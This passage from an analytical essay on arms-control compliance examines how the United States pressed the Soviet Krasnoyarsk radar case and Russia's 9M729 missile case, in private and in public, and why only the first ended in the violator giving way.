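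Leaks are also a danger. Before the special commission session of 1975, several American publications ran stories about the alleged Soviet violations on its agenda, and Moscow complained. A leak at that stage embarrasses the violator, which then finds it harder to give way quietly. A leak years later also embarrasses the accuser, which must then explain why it said nothing. An event report from Tufts University describes a similar risk in peace talks, where prolonged secrecy can leave the public feeling blindsided. Carson, writing about secret wars at E-International Relations, warns that a state may take more risks if it expects its rivals to keep quiet about its actions.

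The detecting state can reduce these problems by setting a deadline and threatening to publish its evidence if the violation continues. The violator then has a reason to answer quickly and can still avoid humiliation by stopping in time. But it has to believe the threat. If the detecting state is known to fear that exposure would lead other states to cheat, or would wreck negotiations it badly wants, the violator may wait.

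## Did public accusation get the Krasnoyarsk radar dismantled?

In July 1983, American analysts found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, on satellite photographs. It became one of the few cases in which a public accuser got what it asked for. But the two governments were also bargaining in private, and the Soviet leaders who agreed to dismantle the radar were not the ones who had started building it.

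### What the rule was for

The treaty let each side build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". From there they could detect missiles coming from abroad. A large radar in the interior might also track warheads falling on nearby targets and guide interceptors to them, which would make it part of a missile defense. The treaty banned nationwide defenses so that both countries would stay vulnerable to retaliation and neither would be tempted to strike first.

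The negotiators singled out large radars because they took long to build. As Koch and colleagues explain, a government could make interceptors and launchers in secret, store them, and deploy them quickly. A large radar took five to seven years to build and was too big to hide from satellites. Keeping such radars out of the interior therefore gave each side years of warning if the other began to prepare a nationwide defense.

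The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border, to the south. It faced northeast, toward a border 4,600 kilometers away, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which gave instructions to American negotiators. Although one of the radar's two buildings was about 270 feet tall, the United States probably took a year or more to notice it, perhaps because analysts had little reason to search that region.

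The treaty did not restrict radars that track objects in space. During the negotiations, the United States asked for the right to approve large radars of this kind, and then for advance notice of them, but Moscow refused both. So the radar was legal if it was for tracking satellites, but illegal in that location if it was for early warning or for guiding interceptors.

### How a secret discovery became a public charge

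The Reagan administration hardly had time to try a purely private complaint. The columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak described the radar in the New York Post on July 27, 1983, the same month it was discovered. Nine days later, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) cited their column and criticized the administration for being "strangely silent". The paper called for the government to publish its evidence and to abandon the treaty unless Moscow could refute that evidence.

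That autumn the United States raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission, which had settled several smaller disputes in the 1970s. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, asked the Soviet Union to stop building until the two sides had resolved the matter. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge "groundless". This confidential exchange also became public when administration sources gave a secret report describing it to the Washington Times, which published the details in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985).

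Meanwhile, the Senate was pressing for an official accusation. On September 15, 1983, it voted 50 to 45 to set aside a proposal by Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, for a presidential report on Soviet compliance (Voteview, *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 237*, 1983). But within two weeks it had voted 93 to 0 to demand one. According to the New York Post's *Senate wants him to bare Kremlin's SALT violations* (1983), the vote gave Reagan a justification for charges that he wanted to make but his diplomatic and political advisers did not.

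Congress wrote its request for a compliance report into law, and Reagan sent the first one in January 1984. In his covering message (Reagan Library, 1984), he noted Congress's request but added that in 1982 he had set up a senior group to study compliance. Congress was therefore strengthening one side of an argument inside the administration rather than forcing an unwilling president to speak.

The reports soon became routine. In 1984 Congress called for more reports and for the release of the harsher study by Reagan's advisory committee. In March 1987 Reagan counted four reports in three years, including that study. He argued in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* that a strong consensus in Congress would help him in negotiations with Moscow. In the early 1990s Congress replaced the report on Soviet violations with a broader one, the forerunner of today's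 compliance report.

A regular report makes it harder for officials to keep quiet about a suspicion, which they could otherwise leave unmentioned for years. They have to call the activity a violation, find a milder term or explain to legislators why they left it out. Once they have called something a violation, they also have to explain dropping the charge.

The administration's official language on the Krasnoyarsk radar became steadily harsher. In January 1984 it reported that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and in February 1985 it called the radar a violation without qualification. In December 1985 it added that the radar went "to the heart of the ABM Treaty" and might be part of preparations for a nationwide defense. In December 1988 it called the radar "a significant violation of a central element" of the treaty, though construction had stopped more than a year earlier.

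### What Moscow said, and what it knew

Starodubov told the Americans in 1983 that the radar would track objects in space, including manned Soviet spacecraft. Ellis replied that it could not track them during launch or landing. The radar also pointed toward the horizon, where missiles appear, while a radar meant for satellites would normally point higher. It closely resembled others that the Soviet Union had described as early-warning radars.

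Moscow told the Americans that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but Soviet officials did not believe this themselves. On December 24, 1986, Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote in an internal note that the radar "contradicts" the treaty because it faced inward to cover the northeastern approach. He also wrote that Moscow had given the Americans "numerous explanations" about space tracking, which the Americans disputed. George Washington University has published the note in translation.

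Two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov, later explained the choice of site. The radar could lawfully have been built near Norilsk, far to the north, but frozen ground and the lack of proper road or rail links would have made construction slow and expensive. The defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff preferred Krasnoyarsk. Savelyev and Detinov wrote that no one could have imagined "such serious political complications", in a passage Michael Krepon quotes in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019).

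By their account, Soviet leaders knew that the site broke the treaty and that the Americans would soon find the radar, but expected them to treat it as a minor technical violation. A clear warning that Washington would make the radar a central issue might have changed the decision to build there, since the saving on construction was modest compared with the trouble that followed.

Former officials have an obvious reason to say they were saving money rather than secretly preparing a missile defense. However, the CIA independently reached a similar view in 1986, concluding that the radar's main job was to detect and track missiles and that it closed the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. Pentagon officials still suspected that it was meant to guide interceptors. Twenty senators later pointed out that the inland site gave up at least six minutes of warning, which seemed strange for an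 early-warning radar. The difficulty of building in the far north answers most of that objection, though it doesn't rule out a second purpose.

### Offers, photographs and a guided tour

After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, he and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, seem to have dropped the space-tracking story in private meetings with American leaders. They offered trades instead. In October 1985, Soviet negotiators suggested stopping work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped building large radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The Soviets argued that these two radars were illegal because they were outside American territory. The United States refused the trade, arguing that it was modernizing older radars that the treaty had allowed to remain.

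In April 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly published a satellite photograph of the site from Space Media Network, a Swedish company. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that it appeared to confirm the American charge. People who distrusted the Reagan administration no longer had to take its word for the radar's existence or location. But Moscow had never denied either, and the photograph could not establish the radar's purpose.

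That September the Soviet Union invited three Democratic congressmen to see the radar, with four staff members and two scientists. They spent four hours there and took about 1,000 photographs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*, they found shoddy buildings at least two years from completion, with no protection against a nuclear blast. They thought the radar was unlikely ever to be used for missile defense and concluded that it did not violate the treaty "at this time". They were also unconvinced by the Soviet claim that it was for tracking objects in space. The State Department suggested that the visit might be a propaganda ploy.

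The administration had the better argument about when a violation begins. The congressmen concluded that an unfinished early-warning radar was not yet illegal, but the rule existed to give each side years of warning, and waiting until the radar was switched on would have used up those years.

The visit helped Moscow less than it must have hoped. The delegation was sympathetic to arms control and its legal verdict favored Moscow, but it also described the radar as badly built and rejected the official explanation for it. In October 1987 the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped construction.

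In November 1987, Shevardnadze, the heads of the defense ministry and the KGB, and others signed a memorandum setting out the next concessions. Moscow could extend the halt if the United States did the same at Fylingdales and agreed to talk about its own radars. As a last resort, Moscow could remove the equipment from Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. By July 1988, Moscow was publicly making a version of that last offer, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

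### Why both American camps made the charge

Opponents of arms control used the Krasnoyarsk radar as proof that treaties with Moscow were worthless, but many of the treaties' best-known defenders also condemned it. Krepon recalls that Paul Warnke, a former arms control negotiator, told Congress at least twice that the radar was a violation. Robert McNamara, the former defense secretary, and Gerard Smith, who had led the ABM Treaty negotiations, said so in print. It would have been hard for them to ask the public to trust the treaty while excusing its clearest breach. The Federation of American Scientists instead played it down as a single vulnerable radar.

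In March 1983, four months before the radar's discovery, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program on defenses against nuclear missiles. The ABM Treaty would not allow the United States to deploy these defenses, and critics suspected that his officials were publicizing Soviet violations to weaken support for the treaty. Some officials did want to be rid of it. William Graham, the White House science adviser, told Reagan in 1988 that it constrained the United States much more than the Soviet Union.

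Moscow badly wanted to preserve the treaty as a barrier to the American program. The radar made that campaign awkward, because whenever Soviet officials called for strict compliance, they could be asked about Krasnoyarsk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, Shevardnadze later admitted to the Soviet parliament that the Soviet Union had been fighting to preserve the treaty while building a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" in open violation of it.

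Foreign governments were harder to mobilize. American teams briefed allies in Europe and Asia, and in October 1985 the administration published a brochure on Soviet missile defenses. The NATO allies agreed that Krasnoyarsk was an illegal early-warning radar but doubted that it was part of a nationwide defense. Koch and colleagues think the allies' views had little or no effect on the outcome.

### A loud charge with few penalties

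The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* observed in March 1985 that the administration had publicly accused Moscow of violations and then done nothing about them. This had prompted demands for American countermeasures, but officials could not agree on any. The Pentagon wanted to commit offsetting violations, the arms control agency wanted to settle old charges before signing new treaties, and the State Department wanted clearer treaties.

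In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the limits of SALT II, which it had been observing without ratifying. He presented this as a response to Soviet violations in general. The United States took no countermeasure specifically in response to Krasnoyarsk.

The administration also weakened its main diplomatic threat, which was to withhold new arms control agreements. In March 1987 Reagan told Congress that compliance with past agreements was "an essential prerequisite" for new ones. Nine months later, with the radar still standing, he and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles. Washington still insisted that it would not conclude START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, until Moscow had dealt with the radar, but the INF Treaty gave Soviet leaders reason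 to wonder whether it meant this.

In June 1988 twenty senators, including Bob Dole, John McCain and Dan Quayle, urged Reagan to declare the radar a material breach. Before a meeting on the question, Colin Powell sent Reagan the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, which noted that no agency was proposing to suspend any part of the treaty, the only step that required such a declaration.

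The officials who met on July 6 were therefore arguing mostly about the signal a declaration would send. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* give the main positions:

- Frank Carlucci, the defense secretary, wanted to make the declaration and consider a response afterward. He warned that if Reagan didn't do it, no later president would.
- Edwin Meese, the attorney general, compared Moscow to a burglar who climbs in through a window and out again. Halting construction did not undo the offense.
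- William Burns, the head of the arms control agency, wanted to use the threat of a declaration as leverage at the treaty review that summer.
- John Whitehead of the State Department thought the existing policy was working, since construction had stopped and Moscow was hinting that it might dismantle the radar.
- Max Kampelman, an arms negotiator, said that "material breach" were "magic words" that would signal an intention to leave the treaty.
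- Paul Nitze, another arms control adviser, expected "zero" practical consequences except delay, as Moscow used the procedures of the Vienna Convention to tie the Americans up for years.
- General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw no material breach until the radar was switched on.

William Webster, the CIA director, agreed that the radar was a material breach but predicted that the Soviets would stall and wait for the next president. Reagan's adviser on Congress expected about twenty senators to object if Reagan did not declare a material breach, and a long series of hearings if he did. Within a week, newspapers were reporting the dispute.

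Reagan decided against making the declaration at the review. On August 8 the White House said that the United States would "have to consider" such a declaration if Moscow did not resolve the violation (Reagan Library, 1988). He never acted on the threat. Two days before leaving office in January 1989, he wrote in his diary that there was no time left to make the change, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the transition to George H. W. Bush.

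The opponents of a declaration were probably right. Moscow had stopped building and was making better offers, and a declaration with no response attached would have shown how little Washington was willing to do. But because the opponents prevailed, six years of accusations carried no specific penalty.

### "Rub its nose in it"

The review took place in Geneva in the last week of August 1988. In the formal sessions, the two sides accused each other for the record. Viktor Karpov, the chief Soviet arms control official, was much more flexible over private lunches with Burns. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review quotes Burns's reports of what Karpov said.

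Karpov conceded that the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to limit its beam so that it could only track objects in space, and to let Americans inspect it. When Burns showed no interest, Karpov said that Moscow might have to destroy the radar, though a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed this. He also asked that, if the Soviet Union changed its position, the United States not "rub its nose in it". Burns insisted on demolition, and the review ended without an agreement.

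Karpov's request fits Kurizaki's argument that a government finds it harder to give way when others are watching. In September Secretary of State George Shultz discussed several face-saving solutions with Shevardnadze. Nitze and Timbie, in *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*, recommended that Moscow destroy the antennas and the buildings that held them but keep other parts of the site for some useful purpose. The two governments could also issue a statement expressing satisfaction with the ABM Treaty. Washington refused Gorbachev's proposal to turn the station into an international space center, which would have left the buildings standing.

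In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. On October 23 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out, and he blamed the military. His account is hard to believe, since he had co-signed the memorandum of November 1987 and Katayev had written his note a year before that.

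Demolition was slow. Bush's officials secretly decided in early 1990 not to hold up START as long as Moscow made reasonable progress on the radar, and Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty in July 1991, before the demolition was finished. In 1992 Washington agreed in principle to let Russia turn what was left into a furniture factory. By February 1993 the larger building was down from nineteen stories to five.

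### Why Moscow gave way

Koch and colleagues think the radar was dismantled mainly because the United States firmly demanded it year after year, and secondarily because Gorbachev came to power. President Bush also credited American firmness in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (1991). Neither source is disinterested. Bush was defending his own government's policy, and the study by Koch and colleagues comes from an institute whose president in 1985, Colin Gray, was already calling for a tougher response to Soviet cheating. Still, the record supports part of their claim.

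American firmness best explains the terms of the settlement. Between 1985 and 1988 the Soviet Union offered to freeze construction, remove the equipment, limit the radar's beam and open a space center. Each offer would have left the buildings in place, and if the United States had accepted any of them, the radar would probably not have come down.

Public accusation explains the timing less well. The American demand hardly changed between 1985 and 1989, while Soviet policy changed a great deal. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, lower military spending, a START treaty and more control over his generals. Earlier Soviet leaders had received the same complaint and ignored it. But a new leader was not enough either. Gorbachev himself defended the radar for more than four years, and gave it up only after Washington had refused every lesser concession he offered.

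The radar was also worth less to Moscow by then. Construction had stopped almost two years earlier, and the CIA thought repairs would take three or four years. Gorbachev could present the radar as his predecessors' mistake. When an American official asked his defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, who had been dumb enough to build it there, Yazov replied that it had not happened on his watch.

The earlier example of a public threat shows how much this could matter. With the radar worth 4 and the humiliation 3, the suspected state gave way only if *q*, the probability that the other side would act, was above 70%. Suppose the radar and the humiliation are now worth only 1 each, while the loss if the other side acts is still 6. Keeping the radar is then worth

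1 × (1 − *q*) − 6 × *q* = 1 − 7*q*.

The state gives way when this is less than −1, so *q* only has to be above about 29%. Gorbachev may have thought Washington was at least that likely to withhold START, even after the INF Treaty had cast doubt on American threats.

The United States could have made the same demand, and linked it to START, in private. Publicity may have mattered mainly because it created what Fearon calls audience costs, which limited what Washington could accept. After both houses of Congress voted overwhelmingly that the radar was a violation, any president who settled for a freeze would have faced an angry Senate when he submitted START. Newspapers reported in 1987 that some American officials were considering solutions short of demolition, but none became policy. No document proves that publicity prevented a compromise, and Reagan's officials might have refused one anyway.

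Publicity also had fewer drawbacks here than it often does. The accusation revealed little about intelligence sources, since Moscow had expected American satellites to find the radar, and the ABM Treaty had no third member that might follow the Soviet example. The Soviet Union could not move or hide a building 270 feet tall, so it could not pretend to comply.

We can't tell from this case whether a private complaint alone would have worked better, because the press had the story before the commission discussed it. Karpov's worry about humiliation suggests publicity may have delayed the settlement. But six years of accusations did not prevent a settlement, and the ABM Treaty survived until the United States withdrew in 2002 for unrelated reasons.

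## Why did neither private nor public pressure stop Russia's 9M729 missile?

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. They destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, and Russia inherited the Soviet obligations. In the 2000s Russia secretly began to develop a cruise missile, the 9M729, that broke the ban. The United States complained in private, accused Russia in public, published details and won the support of its allies. Russia kept the missile, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

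### Two tests that each looked legal

The treaty did not ban missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it let each side test them on land, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The tests had to use a fixed launcher reserved for testing and distinguishable from launchers for ground-based missiles.

In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, told reporters how Russia had exploited this exception (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). He said Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, as if it were testing a missile for ships. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher, as if it were testing a legal short-range weapon. Together the tests let Russia develop a missile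 that had a forbidden range and could be fired from a mobile ground launcher. Coats thought Russia had probably counted on its tests of legal cruise missiles at the same site to provide cover.

The American case therefore depended on showing that the same type of missile had flown in both kinds of test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts are 95% sure that one missile flew too far and 95% sure that another left a mobile launcher, but only 60% sure that the two were of the same type. They are then about 54% sure of a violation (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6). If later flights make them 95% sure of the match, their confidence in a violation rises to about 86%. Analysts could thus see every test clearly and still be unsure for years whether Russia had broken the treaty.

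The treaty also defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out. Cruise missiles can turn, change altitude and land with fuel left over, so a missile that makes a short flight may be able to fly farther. Estimating its range requires other information, such as its weight and fuel capacity.

To prove all this in public, the United States would have had to disclose where individual flights began, how far they went and why analysts thought it was the same missile each time. Moscow could have learned something from each detail about how well American intelligence could watch its test range. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggested that this partly explains why the Obama administration had never released a "smoking gun". No single test was incriminating enough to serve as one.

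### Six years of complaints

Russia began testing the missile in 2008, and the Obama administration had decided by the end of 2011 that the tests were a compliance concern. In *US Says Russia Violated Arms Treaty*, Gordon (2014) reported that Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, first raised the matter with Russian officials in May 2013.

| Date | Step | Months since the first private complaint |
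|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Gottemoeller raises the tests with Russia | 0 |
| January 2014 | Washington briefs a NATO committee, and the New York Times reports it | 8 |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly finds a violation | 14 |
| November 2016 | The treaty's compliance commission meets | 42 |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile (reported in February 2017) | 43 |
| November 2017 | Washington names the missile | 54 |
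| November 2018 | Coats describes the tests | 66 |
| December 2018 | NATO's foreign ministers jointly find a violation | 67 |
| August 2019 | The US withdrawal takes effect | 75 |

About 17 months passed between the end of 2011 and the first complaint to Russia. The United States made its finding public 14 months later, then took another 52 months to explain publicly what Russia had done. By then Russia had finished testing the missile and fielded several battalions of it.

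Private diplomacy continued after the public accusation. Frank Rose, who worked on the issue at the State Department until January 2017, told Congress that talks went on for two more years after the July 2014 finding, leading up to a session of the Special Verification Commission, which the treaty had set up to settle such disputes. He said Russia still would not admit that the missile existed (Rose 2017, *Statement of The Honorable Frank A. Rose*). The White House later counted more than 30 meetings in nearly six years. The United States therefore tried private complaints first and then a mixture of private and public ones, and both failed.

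### An argument about which missile

Russia first responded in 2013 that it had looked into the matter and considered the case closed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises INF Concerns With Russia*. The public finding of July 2014 did little to reopen it. The State Department's report did not identify the missile or include the dates or number of its tests. An official added only that intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in the finding and that the tests had taken place at Kapustin Yar, a range in western Russia.

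The Russian foreign ministry replied that "absolutely no proof has been provided", as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Breaches INF Treaty, U.S. Says* reported. Russia also argued that American armed drones and the target missiles used in missile defense tests broke the treaty, and that the Mk-41 launchers planned for Romania and Poland would break it too. The US Navy uses the Mk-41 to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships.

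The vagueness also confused people who were inclined to believe the charge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) named the R-500, a cruise missile that Russia had first tested in 2007, as the suspected weapon. The federation supported arms control and Schneider was a harsh critic of Russia's compliance record, but in *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty* (2014) he also thought the weapon was "almost certainly the R-500". Others suspected two long-range ballistic missiles, or a naval missile that Russia had tested from the wrong launcher. American officials ruled out the R-500. The mistake was easy to make because the 9M729 closely resembled the R-500, the Iskander launcher's cruise missile, and came from the same design bureau.

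The federation had predicted that the lack of detail would leave the public guessing and let Russia dismiss the charge. But Moscow knew much more than the public. By 2017 the United States had given it the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. Moscow kept asking for more, and Coats said it wanted to find out how the Americans had detected the violation. The request was awkward to refuse in public because an innocent government would also ask for evidence. However, with those coordinates and company names, an innocent government could have worked out which missile the Americans meant.

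Russia changed its denial only when Washington published the missile's designation in November 2017. It then acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but insisted that it could not reach the forbidden range. A year later, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that Russia had fired the missile to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometers. Coats complained that Russia still refused to discuss the earlier, longer flights from the fixed launcher. Arms Control Wonk noted another defense, that the dispute was merely "technical", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the missile was legal.

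In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. Its officials said the 9M729 was slightly longer than the legal 9M728 because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system, not more fuel. No American or NATO officials attended. Andrea Thompson, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said that inspecting the missile would not confirm how far it could fly. She was right, but the boycott also let Russia present its story on camera without being contradicted on the spot.

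Naming the missile was probably the most effective disclosure of the dispute. It ended more than four years of pretense without revealing how the United States had followed the tests. Washington could perhaps have published the name sooner. Withholding a detail that Moscow already knows does little to protect a source from Moscow, although publishing it could still show other governments how good American monitoring is.

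### Did Washington keep quiet to protect New START?

The Senate approved New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in December 2010, about two years after Russia began testing the 9M729. In February 2014 two Republican senators, Kelly Ayotte and Roger Wicker, asked whether the Obama administration had known about possible violations but not fully informed the Senate before the vote. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Good Allies Share Bad News Too*, Senator Marco Rubio suggested that officials might have known even while negotiating New START with Russia.

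Gottemoeller answered in 2015 that the United States had known since 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile, but had learned only later in the test series that it was ground-launched. The treaty allowed Russia to develop missiles for ships and aircraft, so there had been no reason to assume a violation. Coats's description of the tests supports her account, and as a Trump appointee he had no obvious motive to defend the Obama administration. But he didn't say when the missile was first flown from a mobile launcher, so his statement doesn't show what analysts knew in December 2010.

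Lack of evidence is a weaker excuse for the silence after 2011. On November 27, 2012, Gottemoeller and a Pentagon official told a closed hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Russia had violated the treaty, according to two officials who were there. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Knew Russia Violated Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2013) reported that the committee's chairman, John Kerry, was angry with Russia but worried about what would happen if the news spread. He said "We're not going to pass another treaty" if senators knew somebody was cheating.

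Kerry was talking about future treaties, since the Senate had already approved New START. His remark still shows that a leading supporter of arms control, soon to be secretary of state, understood that publicity could hurt the next treaty's chances. The hearing took place six months before the first complaint to Russia and 20 months before the public finding. The State Department's compliance report covering 2012 did not mention the problem. In January 2014 its spokeswoman said officials were still reviewing whether a violation had occurred.

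Some of the complaints from Congress were also unfair. In Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 4*, Senator James Risch said that the administration had kept the information from Congress. But a year earlier, at Kerry's confirmation hearing, Risch had reminded him of the classified briefings on compliance they had both attended. The administration had kept the information from the public and many allies, but it had informed the relevant senators.

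The evidence supports accusing the administration of being slow more than of deceiving the Senate over New START. Congress probably shortened the delay, as it had with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Republican senators held up Gottemoeller's promotion over the issue, and ten of them proposed a law requiring the administration to report what it had told NATO.

### Convincing the allies

European governments had the most to fear from the 9M729, which could reach most of the continent. But the treaty's parties were the United States and the successors of the Soviet Union, so Western European NATO allies could not convene its commission or suspend the treaty. They depended on Washington for both the evidence and the response.

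They also remembered how the treaty had come about. In 1979 NATO had answered a new Soviet missile, the SS-20, by agreeing to put 572 American missiles in five European countries while offering Moscow negotiations. Many Europeans strongly opposed the American missiles, which the INF Treaty later removed. If the treaty collapsed, the argument over such missiles might return. Ministers therefore needed proof they could defend to their voters before making an accusation that could destroy the treaty, especially after the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

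At first, Washington told only some of its allies about the missile. As of November 2013, according to congressional aides, it had briefed certain European governments but not the whole North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body. Governments left out of such a briefing may feel deceived when they hear of it. One Republican aide said the secrecy proved that the administration cared more about Russia than about its allies, and Rubio said it damaged America's reliability.

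The administration briefed NATO's arms control committee in January 2014, but the alliance didn't adopt a joint finding until 59 months later. In the meantime, allies raised the issue with Russia themselves, and at their July 2018 summit they complained of Russian "denials and obfuscation". Russia's behavior helped the American case. It denied having the missile and then, once the missile's name was published, said it was harmless, which made the Russian government hard to keep believing.

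On October 20, 2018, before the allies had reached a joint finding, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's violation, but also China, which had never joined the treaty and was building many missiles of the kind it banned. Coats gave his detailed account almost six weeks later. The fullest public evidence came too late to inform the decision to leave and served mainly to justify it.

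NATO's foreign ministers met in Brussels four days after Coats spoke. According to Reuters' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018), allies led by Germany pressed Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to give diplomacy one last chance because they feared a new arms race in Europe. Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply. In return, the ministers agreed to declare Russia in material breach.

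In NATO's text, the allies "have concluded" for themselves that the 9M729 violates the treaty, and they "strongly support" the American finding of a material breach. Only a party to the treaty could act on a material breach, so that finding was mainly for the United States to make. The ministers also declared that the United States had remained in full compliance, rejecting Russia's complaints about drones and the launcher in Romania. When the 60 days ran out, NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) repeated the joint finding.

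The briefings must have helped, because governments that doubted the evidence could have refused to endorse the joint finding, as Germany and France refused to support the invasion of Iraq. But the allies also had less reason to hold back after Trump's announcement in October 2018. Endorsing the charge earlier might have hastened the treaty's end, whereas after the announcement the treaty was already close to collapse, and endorsing the charge gained the allies 60 days and put the blame on Russia. Their unanimity is therefore weaker proof that they trusted the evidence than it appears.

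### Would anything else have worked?

Russia probably wanted to be rid of the treaty before anyone accused it of cheating. In 2005 senior Russian officials proposed that Russia and the United States withdraw together. They argued that countries near Russia's borders were acquiring missiles that the treaty denied to Russia. The United States declined, and Rose thinks Russia probably decided to develop the new missile around that time. In June 2013, a month after Gottemoeller's first complaint, the Kremlin chief of staff, Sergei Ivanov, said that Russia's observance of the treaty could not last forever.

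Russia could have legally left the treaty on six months' notice. Rose believes it cheated instead because it did not want the blame for ending the treaty. Coats thought it also wanted the United States to remain bound while Russia built the missiles. On either view, exposing the violation would take away some of the benefit of cheating secretly, but it would not make the missile less useful. Mobile launchers are very hard to find and destroy, as the United States learned when it hunted Iraq's in 1991. Rose also suspected that the Russian army wanted missiles like those the navy and air force already had.

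A threat to leave the treaty was therefore a poor way to change Russia's mind. Suppose the missile is worth 4 to Russia, American withdrawal would cost it 2, and *q* is the probability that the United States withdraws. Keeping the missile is then worth

4 − 2*q*,

which is still 2 even if withdrawal is certain. If Russia gives up the missile, it gets 0. Only a loss greater than 4 could make it comply. The former State Department official Stephen Rademaker made this argument without the arithmetic in July 2014, when he told Congress that leaving would be "more of a reward than a punishment".

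In the 1980s NATO did threaten Moscow with a larger loss. NATO expected Moscow to keep its SS-20s unless it faced similar missiles in Western Europe, and Moscow signed the treaty only after NATO had begun to deploy them. The United States could have tried the same approach against the 9M729, in private at first and with a deadline. But Obama decided not to respond with a missile that the treaty banned, and the alternatives his officials considered, such as more sea-launched and air-launched missiles, were legal weapons that the United States already had in some form. Washington announced economic measures against the missile's makers and research on an American equivalent only in December 2017, 55 months after its first complaint and after Russia had deployed the missile.

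A stronger threat would have needed European countries willing to host new missiles, and Rose warned that asking them would be highly controversial. In June 2019 NATO's defense ministers said the alliance did not intend to put new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe and would not "mirror what Russia does". European governments wanted the treaty to survive because they feared another missile crisis, but that fear also weakened the threat most likely to save it.

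The case for accusing Russia publicly sooner is mixed. A public charge in 2009 or 2010 might have been a mistake, because analysts could not yet rule out a naval missile. In 2012 the evidence was better, relations were less hostile, and Russia was still three years from finishing its tests, so stopping would have meant abandoning less work. By July 2014 Russia had annexed Crimea, and its foreign ministry could dismiss the missile charge as one more baseless American claim, like those about eastern Ukraine. But Russia could have denied an earlier charge just as easily. The main benefit of an earlier charge would probably have been to give allied governments longer to study the evidence and prepare a response before the missile entered service.

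The Trump administration also gave Russia little assurance that compliance would save the treaty. If China's missiles were reason enough for the United States to build its own, it might leave the treaty even if Russia scrapped the 9M729. The American terms hardened too. In December 2018, Thompson said that Russia could either scrap the system or change it so that it no longer exceeded the permitted range, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Says Russia Must Scrap Or Modify Novator Missile System* (2018). At talks in Geneva the following month, the United States would accept only the destruction of the missiles, launchers and supporting equipment. It rejected Russia's offer to display the missile and demonstrate its range if the Americans showed that their launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles.

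The tougher demand, that Russia destroy the missiles rather than limit their range, had a sound legal basis. Once Russia had tested one missile of a type to a forbidden range as a ground-launched weapon, the treaty banned every missile of that type, even if Russia later shortened its range. Destruction is also easier to verify than a promise to limit range, though Russia could still have hidden some of these small missiles. The Krasnoyarsk radar had been too big to hide, and Gorbachev wanted agreements with Washington more than Putin did after 2014.

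Rose had advised the new administration in 2017 to make sure Russia took the blame for the treaty's end. The campaign partly succeeded by that more modest standard. All NATO governments publicly blamed Russia, although the United States was the first to suspend the treaty and the one that formally withdrew.

### The missile in Ukraine

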